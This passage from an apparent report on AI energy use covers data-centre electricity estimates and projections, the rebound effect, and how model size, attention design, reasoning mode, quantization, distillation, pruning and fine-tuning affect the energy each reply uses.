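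Dividing the totals by the figures per reply gives a rough idea of how much of the footprint the per-reply figures leave out. The mineral total is equivalent to about 4 billion replies and the carbon total to about 18 billion. The model can't have written more than about 4 billion such replies, because they would have used more minerals than the total. Those replies would account for less than a quarter of the carbon, so most of it must have come from training and other work. This assumes that the reply in Mistral's example was typical and that the per-reply figures stayed the same throughout.

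Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 includes about 750 million litres of water. Roughly three quarters of that is for the data centre, based on 1.8 litres per kWh, which is a general average for data centres and not a measurement of xAI's site. The rest is for generating electricity from natural gas. Spread over 730 billion requests, the total would be about one millilitre per request, four times the cooling water that Google reports for answering a prompt.

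### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates data-centre electricity consumption from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, the power each server draws, how heavily it is used and the building's energy overhead. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts consumption at 416 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17 per cent. The 2025 figure is slightly more than 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity.

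AI accounts for a minority of data centre electricity use. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies they used less than about 155 TWh in 2025, or under a third of the total. This is only a proxy for AI's share, since ordinary data centres also run some AI.

Averaged over the year, 155 TWh is about 18 GW. Ostrovsky writes that AI was using tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand. The two figures are compatible, because consumption in AI-focused centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025 alone. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI chips have the computing power of about 20 million H100s. That many H100s would draw about 26 GW, at just under 1.3 kW each including other equipment and cooling, which is also consistent with these figures. The actual chips would draw less to the extent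 that newer ones do more work per watt.

Ordinary chat accounts for very little of this consumption. The IEA calculated that 10 billion requests a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. Final training runs don't account for much either, since about 500 runs the size of Grok 4's would use 155 TWh. The remainder presumably goes on experiments, images, video, AI agents and business systems, but the companies have not published a breakdown.

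The IEA gives four cases for all data centres:

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | current trends, with supply shortages | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Lift-Off | faster adoption, shortages ease | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| High Efficiency | same demand as Base, more efficient models and equipment | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | slower adoption, less investment | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

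The cases differ little in 2030 because shortages limit how fast anyone can build. A transformer takes two to three years to arrive, and a grid connection can take five to ten. Production of the specialised memory in AI chips can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. The agency treats its 2035 figures as exploratory. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for the website Carbon Brief, that the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, left the main scenarios for the whole energy system much as they were a year earlier.

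Ostrovsky's projection is steeper than the IEA's. AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if power needs keep roughly doubling each year, as they have recently. The IEA bases its projection on what factories can ship, and expects American data centres of every kind to have an installed capacity of 100 GW in 2030. Its method is probably safer for the next two or three years, when factory output limits growth, and has less of an advantage after that.

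Data centres cluster, so their local effects can be far larger than their global share of electricity use suggests. In some states and cities, they use 20 to 30 per cent of the electricity. In Alberta, developers asked to connect 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW. Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) reports that 140 proposed schemes could need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, though many such proposals never go ahead. The effect on prices is disputed. Between 2019 and 2024, American states with faster demand growth generally did not see larger price rises, perhaps because new customers help pay for a grid with spare capacity. Prices can rise where capacity is tight. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor that found data centres contributed up to a quarter of a 76 per cent rise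 in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest in the year to early 2026, but some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. Air pollution depends on the power source. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, for the data centre that trained Grok 4, and University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

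### Why efficiency has not reduced the total

According to the IEA, energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. If both figures are right, the amount of AI work grew about fifteenfold in a year, while the major providers reported a threefold rise in active users. Training may account for part of the difference, and heavier tasks account for another part. The IEA estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 0.05 Wh of GPU energy for a simple text reply and about 50 Wh for a task it carries out as an agent with reasoning on.

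Economists use the term rebound effect for the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. If it exceeds the saving, they call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The IEA applies the term to AI, arguing that lower costs and more capable tools encourage wider use. Ostrovsky likewise concludes that larger models and growing demand have outweighed the savings from efficiency.

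Demand has clearly outpaced efficiency, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the demand exists because of efficiency gains. People also use AI more because the models have improved, and companies are building data centres in the hope of future revenue. Measuring the rebound would require an estimate of how much people would have used AI if energy per task had not fallen, and neither the IEA nor Ostrovsky provides one.

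Those who doubt that electricity consumption must keep rising can cite the 2010s. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the work done by the world's data centres grew by 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent. Servers became more efficient, operators ran more tasks on each machine, and companies moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud facilities. Forecasts from that period that predicted runaway growth in electricity use were badly wrong.

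This is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but conditions have changed. Computing work grew by about 26 per cent a year in that period, slowly enough for efficiency to keep pace. Some of the savings also can't be repeated. Moving servers from a building with a PUE of 1.6 to one with 1.2 cuts total electricity use by a quarter. The largest cloud companies' data centres already average about 1.13, so even perfect cooling and power supply would cut their electricity use by less than 12 per cent. Leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by 30 to 40 per cent a year, but the IEA notes that these gains are gradually slowing.

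Rebound can weaken the energy argument for small models while supporting the argument that they widen access to AI. If a cheap model leads a health ministry to answer five times as many questions, the energy saving may disappear, but the extra use is the goal for someone who wants more clinics to have AI.

### Could public institutions change the total?

Even on generous assumptions, using small models for public institutions' ordinary chat requests would probably have little effect on total electricity demand. Suppose these institutions worldwide send a billion requests a day, a tenth of the volume in the IEA's example, and each request uses 1 Wh. If small models cut this energy use by 90 per cent, they would save about 0.33 TWh a year. That is 0.07 per cent of the electricity data centres used in 2025, and close to the energy of one training run for Grok 4. At the 2025 growth rate, the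 rise in data centres' electricity use would offset the saving in about two days.

The answer changes if the requests become long agent tasks. A billion such tasks a day, at 50 Wh each, would use about 18 TWh a year, and saving nine tenths of that electricity would cut the IEA's 2030 projection by 1.7 per cent. A rich country's tax authority might one day run agents at that scale, but institutions short of money, connectivity and staff are unlikely to account for much of the demand.

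Choosing smaller models would save more electricity if everyone did it. The IEA's High Efficiency case includes matching model size to the task, along with other efficiency improvements, across the whole economy. In that case, data centres use 77 TWh (8 per cent) less electricity in 2030 than in the Base Case, but still far more than in 2025. The actual saving may be smaller, because the case assumes that demand stays the same, with no rebound from greater efficiency. It also allows for some computing to move from data centres to local devices, whose electricity use is not counted in the total.

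## How model size affects energy use

A smaller model does less calculation per token, so it should use less electricity. Measurements within one family of models match this expectation almost exactly. But across all the models an institution could choose from, size is a poor guide to electricity use, mainly because some models generate far more text than others.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

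A language model handles a request in two phases, called prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on them in parallel, fetching each block of parameters from memory once and applying it to every token. With a 300-token prompt, each fetch supports 300 tokens' worth of arithmetic, so the chip's calculation speed limits how fast prefill runs.

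During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch all the active parameters again for each token. With a single user, it does only one token's worth of arithmetic per fetch. An H200 can fetch 2.4 trillion two-byte parameters per second, enough for 4.8 trillion FLOP per second. That is about half a per cent of what the chip can do, because its arithmetic units spend the rest of the time waiting for data.

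In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) measured the energy used in both phases, reading the prompt and writing the reply. They ran 10,000 conversations that ended with the user saying "thank you" through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. The chip drew 684 watts while reading and 293 watts while writing, but writing took so much longer that each output token used about 35 times as much energy as each prompt token. The average reply used 0.245 Wh, including the server's processor and memory, which is about the same as Google's median prompt. The small model used this much partly because the team ran the conversations one at a time instead of in batches and stored each parameter in four bytes.

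### The speed limit

Memory sets a ceiling on how fast any machine can write for one user:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The number of bytes a model reads per token is its number of active parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, reads 35 GB per token. Some compact desktop computers sold for running models can read about 256 GB per second from memory, which limits this model to 7.3 tokens per second (256 ÷ 35). At that speed, a 300-token reply takes at least 41 seconds, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning take more than 11 minutes. A clerk drafting a letter could wait 41 seconds, but probably not 11 minutes.

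Actual speeds are lower. Delavande and colleagues' software, which was not optimised for speed, achieved about 44 per cent of the memory's rated bandwidth. At that rate the desktop would generate about three tokens per second. To speed this up, the office would need faster memory or a model with fewer bytes to read. A faster processor would not help much, and batching would not make any one person's answer arrive sooner.

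Memory speed also links a model's size to its energy use. A chip still draws hundreds of watts while it waits for data from memory, so a model whose weights take twice as long to read uses roughly twice the energy per token.

### Size within one family

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, tested this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model ran on one Nvidia A100 chip, received a 64-token prompt and wrote exactly 256 tokens. The results lie close to a straight line:

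energy in joules = 28.2 + 57.7 × billions of parameters

In this fit, size accounts for 99.8 per cent of the variation in energy (R² = 0.998). By this formula, the 14-billion-parameter model uses 836 joules (0.23 Wh) and the smallest uses 57 joules (0.016 Wh). The smallest model has 1/28 of the parameters but uses about 1/15 of the energy, because some of the work does not shrink with the model.

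The family has only five models in this range, and a good fit to five points is not strong evidence by itself, but the result is convincing because it matches what the memory limit predicts. But an office would see a smaller difference on its electricity bill, because the team subtracted the chip's idle power, which is the same for every model.

The formula also assumes a fixed answer length. When Delavande and colleagues let the length of replies to "thank you" vary, up to 256 tokens, larger models tended to write longer replies than smaller ones from the same family. The gap in energy use between small and large Qwen2.5 models could therefore be wider in ordinary use than the formula suggests.

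### Attention and long texts

Energy use follows model size less closely when the models come from different developers. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on an A100. In the first experiment, energy per token rose with size, from 1.6 joules for a 1.3-billion-parameter model to 4.9 for Mistral-7B. But in the batching experiment, the baseline runs, with the same prompt length and one request at a time, used 3.7 joules per token for Gemma-2-2B and 3.9 for both Phi-3 Mini and Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B, so the ranking by size is not reliable even within this paper.

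One reason for such differences is the design of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the model stores a set of numbers for each token in a key-value cache. It reads the cache each time it writes a token, so it must fetch more bytes as the text gets longer. In the original design, each of the model's attention heads (units that compare tokens in different ways) has its own part of the cache. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one part. Some also limit how far back attention extends.

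Chkir and colleagues found that lengthening the prompt from 128 to 1,800 tokens raised the energy used per output token by 17 to 18 per cent in two models with the original design. The rise was only 3 to 4 per cent in the two models with newer designs, which is smaller than the variation between repeat measurements.

The effect is much larger on a busy server, where the chip has to read a separate cache for every user. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, analysed 13 dense models on an H100 that handled up to 1,024 requests at once. Qwen2 1.5B, which has grouped attention, wrote 49 tokens per joule. Meta's older OPT 1.3B, which does not, managed 21, although it is slightly smaller. The team fitted one formula to all 13 models:

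energy = *a d*² *L n* + *b d L R* (*n m* + *m*²/2) + (*c* + *e d L*) *m*

Here *n* is the number of prompt tokens and *m* the number of output tokens. *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), and *R* measures how little the attention heads share, from 1 in the original design to 1/7 in one of the models. The other letters are constants. The first term is the energy for reading the prompt, the second for reading the cache, and the third for the rest of the work of writing the output. When the team left out a model and predicted its energy from the others, the average error was 13 per cent. The formula does not include parameter count, although *d* and *L* largely determine that count.

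Doubling the length of a long answer more than doubles its energy use because of the *m*² term. Studies disagree about how much prompt length matters. Wang and colleagues found that lengthening a prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens made almost no difference to the total energy. In the SIMPLE formula, a 5,000-token prompt accounts for 64 per cent of the energy of a request with a 247-token answer. Batching explains most of this difference. It greatly reduces the energy needed to write an answer but saves little when the model reads a prompt, because reading already keeps the arithmetic units busy.

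Energy per output token can therefore mislead an office that gives a model long documents and wants short answers. *SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper using the same measurements, found a 33-fold difference in energy per output token between the best and worst combinations of prompt and answer length, with long prompts and short answers the worst. By the SIMPLE formula, Llama 3.1 8B uses about 18 joules to read a 1,000-token letter and name the right department in five tokens, and about 20 joules to answer a 100-token question in 500 tokens. The first task uses about 90 times as much energy per output token, even though it uses slightly less in total.

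Processing very long texts takes a lot of energy. The median request to GitHub Copilot's coding agent includes about 68,000 tokens of context. Under the SIMPLE formula, Llama 3.1 8B would use 1,788 joules (0.50 Wh) on such a request, 13 times as much as on one with 5,000 tokens. If the server has kept the cache from an earlier request and reads only the 5,000 new tokens, the estimate falls to 669 joules, still nearly five times as much as for the 5,000-token request. These estimates are rough because the longest prompt in the underlying measurements had only 4,096 tokens.

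### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses less energy than its total size suggests. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion for each token. At one byte per parameter, it fills 30 GB of memory but reads only about 3 GB per token. On the 256 GB/s desktop, it can generate at most about 85 tokens per second, compared with 8 or 9 for a dense model of the same size.

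Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their blocks of parameters for each token, save energy, but less than their active parameter count suggests. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-30B-A3B used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense Qwen3-32B, although it activates about a tenth as many parameters. Wang and colleagues measured a 2.4-fold gain in generation speed over a dense model of similar size. Choosing which blocks to use took 19 to 28 per cent of the generation time. On a busy server, different users' tokens also need different blocks, so the chip reads many of them at every step.

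Total size still has some effect. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B-A22B, which activates 22 billion parameters, used more energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter model because it needed more chips to hold all its parameters.

### Answer length and reasoning mode

Models also differ in how much they write, especially in reasoning mode, which some developers call thinking. In this mode, users may see only a few lines of the text they pay for. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens account for a median of 94.7 per cent of the token cost when the mode is on.

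Estimates of how much energy reasoning adds vary because they compare different things. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used 95 joules for a chat reply with reasoning off and 2,192 joules for a problem with reasoning on, a 23-fold difference. The answers to the problems were 11 times as long, and each token used about twice as much energy because the longer caches left room for fewer users on the chip. But the problems were also harder than the chats. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) compares the two modes on the same questions. Reasoning increased energy use by 76 per cent on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and by 21 per cent on an easier set. The energy per token was nearly identical in the two modes, so almost all of the increase came from generating more tokens.

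### The Oxford study

The broadest measurements come from Yang and Armour (2026) at the University of Oxford. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, they tested 86 open-weight models with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters, half dense and half mixture-of-experts. They counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration and ran all 134 configurations on seven benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and software tool use.

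Yang and Armour ran the models on six systems, from a gaming graphics card to a server with eight H100s. They sorted the models into three groups by the memory they need (up to 32, 96 or 512 GB) and compared models within each group on the same machine. They kept a constant queue of requests so that the chips were always busy, and measured energy while each model answered the actual test questions. Measuring energy on the actual questions is the study's main strength, because the figures reflect how much text each model writes.

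Energy use was only loosely related to model size. The rank correlation between energy and active parameters was between 0.28 and 0.52 in the three groups, where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between energy and the number of tokens written was higher, at 0.70 to 0.79. Grouping models by memory needs probably weakens the correlation with size, because models within a group differ less in size than the full set. The comparison within a group is still the relevant one for a buyer with a particular machine.

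Counting tokens is not enough to rank energy use either, as it put 18 to 24 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. Gemma-3-12B and the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B wrote almost the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

In Yang and Armour's main comparison, 61 of the 82 configurations were dominated, meaning that another configuration was better on either score or energy use and no worse on the other. Depending on the group, the dominated configurations' median energy use was 2.6 to 4.8 times that of the lowest-energy alternative that scored at least as well.

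In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning on scored 77.6 and used an average of 1,307 Wh per benchmark run across the seven benchmarks, or about 3.4 Wh per question. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B with reasoning off scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh per run, or about 0.13 Wh per question. The two models have similar total sizes, but Granite uses all of its 30 billion parameters for every token, while Gemma uses about 4 billion. The 27-fold difference in energy use therefore reflects both the number of parameters used per token and whether reasoning was on.

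The study compared 44 pairs of runs, each using the same model on the same hardware with reasoning on and off, to isolate the effect of reasoning. Turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, though the score fell in eight pairs. The benefit varied greatly by developer, from a median gain of 20.6 points for Nvidia's Nemotron models to a median loss of 0.7 for Alibaba's Qwen models. Models that already scored well without reasoning tended to gain less.

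Some of those losses come from the limits on answer length. The study allowed between 4,000 and 32,000 output tokens, depending on the benchmark, and a model that reached the limit before giving its answer got no credit. Reasoning raised the share of truncated answers from 3 to 17 per cent. For the four Qwen configurations with the largest losses, the share was between 25 and 62 per cent.

Yang and Armour reran four reasoning configurations with limits of up to 128,000 tokens. Scores rose by 7 to 25 points on the 2026 AIME and by 6 to 21 on the programming test, while energy use rose to as much as 6.1 times the earlier figure. For the last doubling of the limit, one model used 1 Wh for each extra AIME point and another used 239 Wh. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from last to first of the four on the AIME. The 4.5-point gain therefore applies to the limits under which it was measured, and higher limits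 would produce larger gains but use more energy. Tokens near the end of a very long answer used two to five times as much energy as those near the beginning.

Lower precision saved about a quarter of the energy, which is much less than the differences between models. Changing the hardware changed how much energy the models used but hardly changed their ranking.

The study measures only chip energy, which can affect comparisons between machines. When Yang and Armour counted only the graphics processor in Nvidia's small GB10 desktop, the desktop used 39 per cent less energy than a large workstation card. When they included the desktop's memory and main processor, it used 3 per cent more. The card's reading already includes its memory, but not the computer around it. The study also does not cover closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, or any model above 400 billion parameters.

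The heavy load is a more serious limitation for a small office. Sending requests one at a time to the eight-H100 server made energy per token 6.6 times higher on average. In this test, which covered only seven configurations, energy per token also rose with active parameters, from 9.8 joules at 12 billion to 33 joules at 70 billion. Size may therefore matter more on a lightly used computer than the main correlations suggest, provided the models write answers of similar length.

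### When the smaller model uses more energy

A small model uses more energy than a larger one when:

small model's tokens ÷ large model's tokens > large model's energy per token ÷ small model's energy per token

Wang and colleagues' formula for the Qwen2.5 family gives the energy per token for one lightly loaded chip. These models have no reasoning mode, so the figures below show how much energy models of these sizes would use if they wrote at length. We assume that energy use grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

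| Parameters | 300-token answer | 5,000 tokens with reasoning | Tokens needed to match the 14B model's 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.02 Wh | 0.31 Wh | 4,400 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.04 Wh | 0.62 Wh | 2,200 |
| 3 billion | 0.07 Wh | 1.09 Wh | 1,250 |
| 7 billion | 0.14 Wh | 2.34 Wh | 580 |
| 14 billion | 0.27 Wh | 4.54 Wh | 300 |

At 5,000 tokens, even the smallest model uses slightly more energy than the 14-billion-parameter model uses to answer directly. That length is not unusual, since the problem-solving answers in Chung and colleagues' tests averaged 6,988 tokens. If both models answer directly, the small one uses much less energy.

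A small model can also use more energy than a larger one when both reason, because it may need more text to reach the same result. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues combined published AIME scores with the SIMPLE formula. Qwen3-1.7B reached 46 per cent accuracy with about 11,900 tokens and an estimated 2,265 joules. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters reached 44 per cent with about 8,100 tokens and an estimated 1,363 joules. In *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark that counts tokens as well as correct answers, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5 per cent right, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5 per cent right. The smaller model did more than twice as much calculation, if we count only active parameters and tokens. It might still have used less energy, since the larger one has to run on several chips.

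These are hard mathematics and reasoning problems, and few public offices need a model to solve them. The more likely mistake is to leave reasoning on for simple work. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a test on consumer hardware, found that a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models because it reasons by default. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a tenfold increase would raise its energy use to that of a 12-billion-parameter model that answers directly. For sorting letters or filling in forms, turning reasoning off would probably save most of that energy with little loss of accuracy.

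## How models are made smaller

Whether a model fits on an office's computer depends on work that its developers did earlier. They can store a model's parameters in fewer bits, remove some of them, or train a small model well enough that a particular job no longer needs a large one. Most institutions will only download the result, but it helps to know how developers made it, because some methods reduce memory use, others reduce the amount of calculation, and neither always reduces electricity use.

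### Quantization

Developers usually publish a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to numbers with fewer bits, most often 8 or 4. The model keeps all its parameters, but each one is less exact.

Four bits can represent 16 values. In the simplest version, software chooses one scale for each block of 32 parameters. If the parameters in a block lie between −0.8 and 0.7, a scale of 0.1 lets the whole numbers from −8 to 7 cover the range. A parameter of 0.33 then becomes 3, which stands for 0.3. The file stores the whole numbers and the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies each whole number by the scale to recover the approximate parameter.

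More careful methods use sample text to decide how to round. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer and makes up for rounding errors by adjusting the parameters it has not yet rounded. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) finds the parameters that most affect the results and protects them from rounding errors. Neither method retrains the model, so volunteers can quantize new models and publish the files.

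The memory needed for the parameters is:

bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8

| Model | Bits | Memory | Smallest typical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 | 16 GB | gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| 8 billion parameters | 4 | 4 GB | ordinary laptop, or a phone with plenty of memory |
| 70 billion parameters | 16 | 140 GB | two H100 data-centre chips (80 GB each) |
| 70 billion parameters | 4 | 35 GB | workstation card with 48 GB, or a compact desktop with 128 GB |

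Real files are larger than the formula predicts. The "4-bit" file used in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores 4.88 bits per parameter, because it includes the scales and keeps some parameters at 6 bits. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 43 GB. The gap was wider for the Llama 3.1 8B files in *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger* (Verdadero, Drobnjak and colleagues, 2025), a report from UNESCO and University College London. The original takes 16.06 GB and the three 4-bit versions take 5.59 to 5.86 GB. About a billion of this model's parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers, and quantization software often leaves those at 16 bits. The tables would then take 2.1 GB and the other parameters, at 4 bits each, 3.5 GB, for a total of 5.6 GB.

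The device also needs memory for the key-value cache. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so a 30,000-token case file adds 4 GB, as much as the model's parameters take at 4 bits. A laptop that runs the model without trouble on short letters can run out of memory on a long file.

Quantization also lets a machine run a larger model than it otherwise could. In November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. A model of that size takes 54 GB at 16 bits per weight but about 16 GB at 4.88 bits. The loss in quality is usually small. Abkin and colleagues cite tests in which 4-bit models stayed close to the originals on general benchmarks, but in another test they lost 10 to 15 per cent of their accuracy on agent tasks such as simulated science experiments.

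### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In the simple version that Epoch AI describes, the teacher generates a large set of high-quality text, and the developer trains the student on it.

A more complex version also uses the teacher's internal calculations, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives "clinic" a 60 per cent chance of coming next and "hospital" 30 per cent. The student learns that both words fit, whereas ordinary text would show only the word the writer chose. Companies with closed models seldom share these probabilities in full, so outsiders mostly have to work from the teacher's answers.

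A distilled model takes no more memory or energy per token than any other model of its size and design, but a larger model must be trained first. Several of the small models in the UNESCO report's experiments are distilled, including DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters.

Having the teacher write the training text uses little energy. At the 3.91 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues estimated for each long reasoning answer, a million of them take 3.9 MWh, less than 1 per cent of the 640 MWh needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Training the teacher can take hundreds of times more than those 640 MWh, but its developer would probably have trained it anyway, so it would be unfair to attribute all of that energy to the student. Small models can't replace large ones entirely, because if developers stopped training large models, they would lose one of the main ways to improve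 small ones.

### Pruning

Pruning removes the parts of a trained model that contribute least. Software runs sample text through the model, scores each part by how much it affects the results, and deletes those with the lowest scores. Developers then usually train the remaining model for a while to recover lost accuracy.

Deleting individual parameters leaves zeros scattered through the model. Most chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so this saves little time or energy unless the chip and software can skip the zeros. Deleting whole layers leaves a smaller model that runs faster on any machine, but this is cruder and tends to do more damage. DistilBART, one of the summarising models in the UNESCO report, keeps all 12 of the original's layers for reading text but only 6 of its 12 for writing, which reduces it from 406 million to 306 million parameters. Its developers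 combined pruning with distillation, as is common.

A model can also skip parts of itself while it runs. Masthan Ali and colleagues describe one system that skips layers when the input is simple and compresses redundant tokens. It cut power use by 38 per cent and running time by 37 per cent. Another, which masks some parameters and reuses calculations that barely change, cut carbon emissions by up to 56 per cent. Each system combines two techniques, so these figures don't show how much was saved by skipping parts of the model. Skipped layers also stay in memory, because the next request may need them.

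### More and better training data

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best results for a given amount of compute. The first Apertus 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

The Swiss team could have followed the 20-token rule and used the same 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model with about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been more capable, but it would have needed nearly ten times as much compute to generate each token and would not have fit on a laptop. Developers who expect heavy use, or who expect their users to have modest hardware, therefore train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which Epoch AI calls overtraining.

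Better training data also makes small models more capable. Developers filter out repetitive or badly written pages and add text that a larger model has written for the purpose, which is a form of distillation. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium (April 2024) and Phi-4 (December 2024) both have about 14 billion parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Phi-3 Medium scored 33 per cent and Phi-4 scored 57.5 per cent, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. Microsoft attributes much of the gain to training data written by a larger model. Phi-4 has no separate reasoning mode, so long hidden reasoning does not explain the higher score.

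### Fine-tuning for one task

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a single job, such as letters paired with the departments that should receive them. The model stays the same size, but if fine-tuning makes one with 300 million parameters good enough for the job, the office no longer needs one with 8 billion.

Adjusting every parameter of a model takes far more memory than running it, because the software also has to store the pending changes and a history of earlier ones. The total is typically about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the extra memory use by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, which has 16.8 million entries, the addition is the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, with 65,536 entries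 in total. The software then trains only 0.4 per cent as many numbers, and an office can keep one model with a small add-on for each task.

The addition can be even smaller. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, and raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When the model instead learned by copying worked examples, it needed an addition 100 to 1,000 times as large to do as well. Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had nearly all of the ability. A model trained on little text in a local language would need a much larger addition to work in that language.

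### The UNESCO experiments

The UNESCO report, published in July 2025, is widely cited as evidence that small models save energy. Its team ran Llama 3.1 8B on one gaming graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3090 Ti with 24 GB of memory, and estimated its energy use with CodeCarbon. The model summarised BBC articles, translated between English and other languages such as Hindi, and answered questions about passages from science textbooks.

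The team scored the answers with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare their meaning with that of human-written answers. The scores, which the report labels "accuracy", measure similarity, and a translation that gets a medicine's dose wrong can still be very similar to the correct one.

The team tested the original model, three 4-bit versions of it (one each made with the bitsandbytes software (BNB), GPTQ and AWQ), and small models that other developers had fine-tuned for each task. The table gives the energy per answer, with the score in brackets.

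| Task | Original, 16 bits | BNB | GPTQ | AWQ | Task-specific models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.122 Wh (70.5) | 0.091 Wh (69.5) | 0.074 Wh (69.0) | 0.066 Wh (71.2) | 0.008 Wh (74.2) |
| Translation | 0.112 Wh (84.2) | 0.077 Wh (83.8) | 0.067 Wh (83.7) | 0.056 Wh (81.7) | 0.003 Wh (86.6) |
| Question answering | 0.025 Wh (90.0) | 0.023 Wh (89.1) | 0.019 Wh (89.9) | 0.016 Wh (87.3) | 0.001 Wh (92.7) |

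In the report, quantization reduced energy use by an average of 22 per cent with BNB, 35 per cent with GPTQ and 44 per cent with AWQ across summarization, translation and question answering. BNB saved 31 per cent on translation but only 8 per cent on question answering, although the report describes the savings as similar across tasks. AWQ saved the most energy and slightly improved the summaries, but scored about 2.5 points lower on each of the other two tasks.

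The three quantized files are almost the same size, and the smallest, BNB's, saved the least energy. Energy use evidently depends on how efficiently the software handles the rounded numbers, as well as on how many bytes the chip has to read.

In a separate test of length, Verdadero and colleagues started with a 400-word prompt and a 400-word answer, which together used 1.03 Wh. Halving the prompt saved 5 per cent of the energy, while halving the answer saved 54 per cent, because writing a token takes far more energy than reading one. Shortening the answer is the easiest saving for an office to copy because it only requires telling the model to be brief, though the shorter answer must still be useful.

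The task-specific models used the least energy by far. The report says they used 15 to 50 times less than Llama and gave better answers. (The rounded figures in the table give ratios of about 15, 37 and 25.) The "large" model in this comparison fits on a laptop, and the task-specific ones, with 61 to 570 million parameters, are tiny by current standards. Most of the question-answering models can only mark the answer in a passage, not write one. This takes very little energy but fails if the passage doesn't contain the answer.

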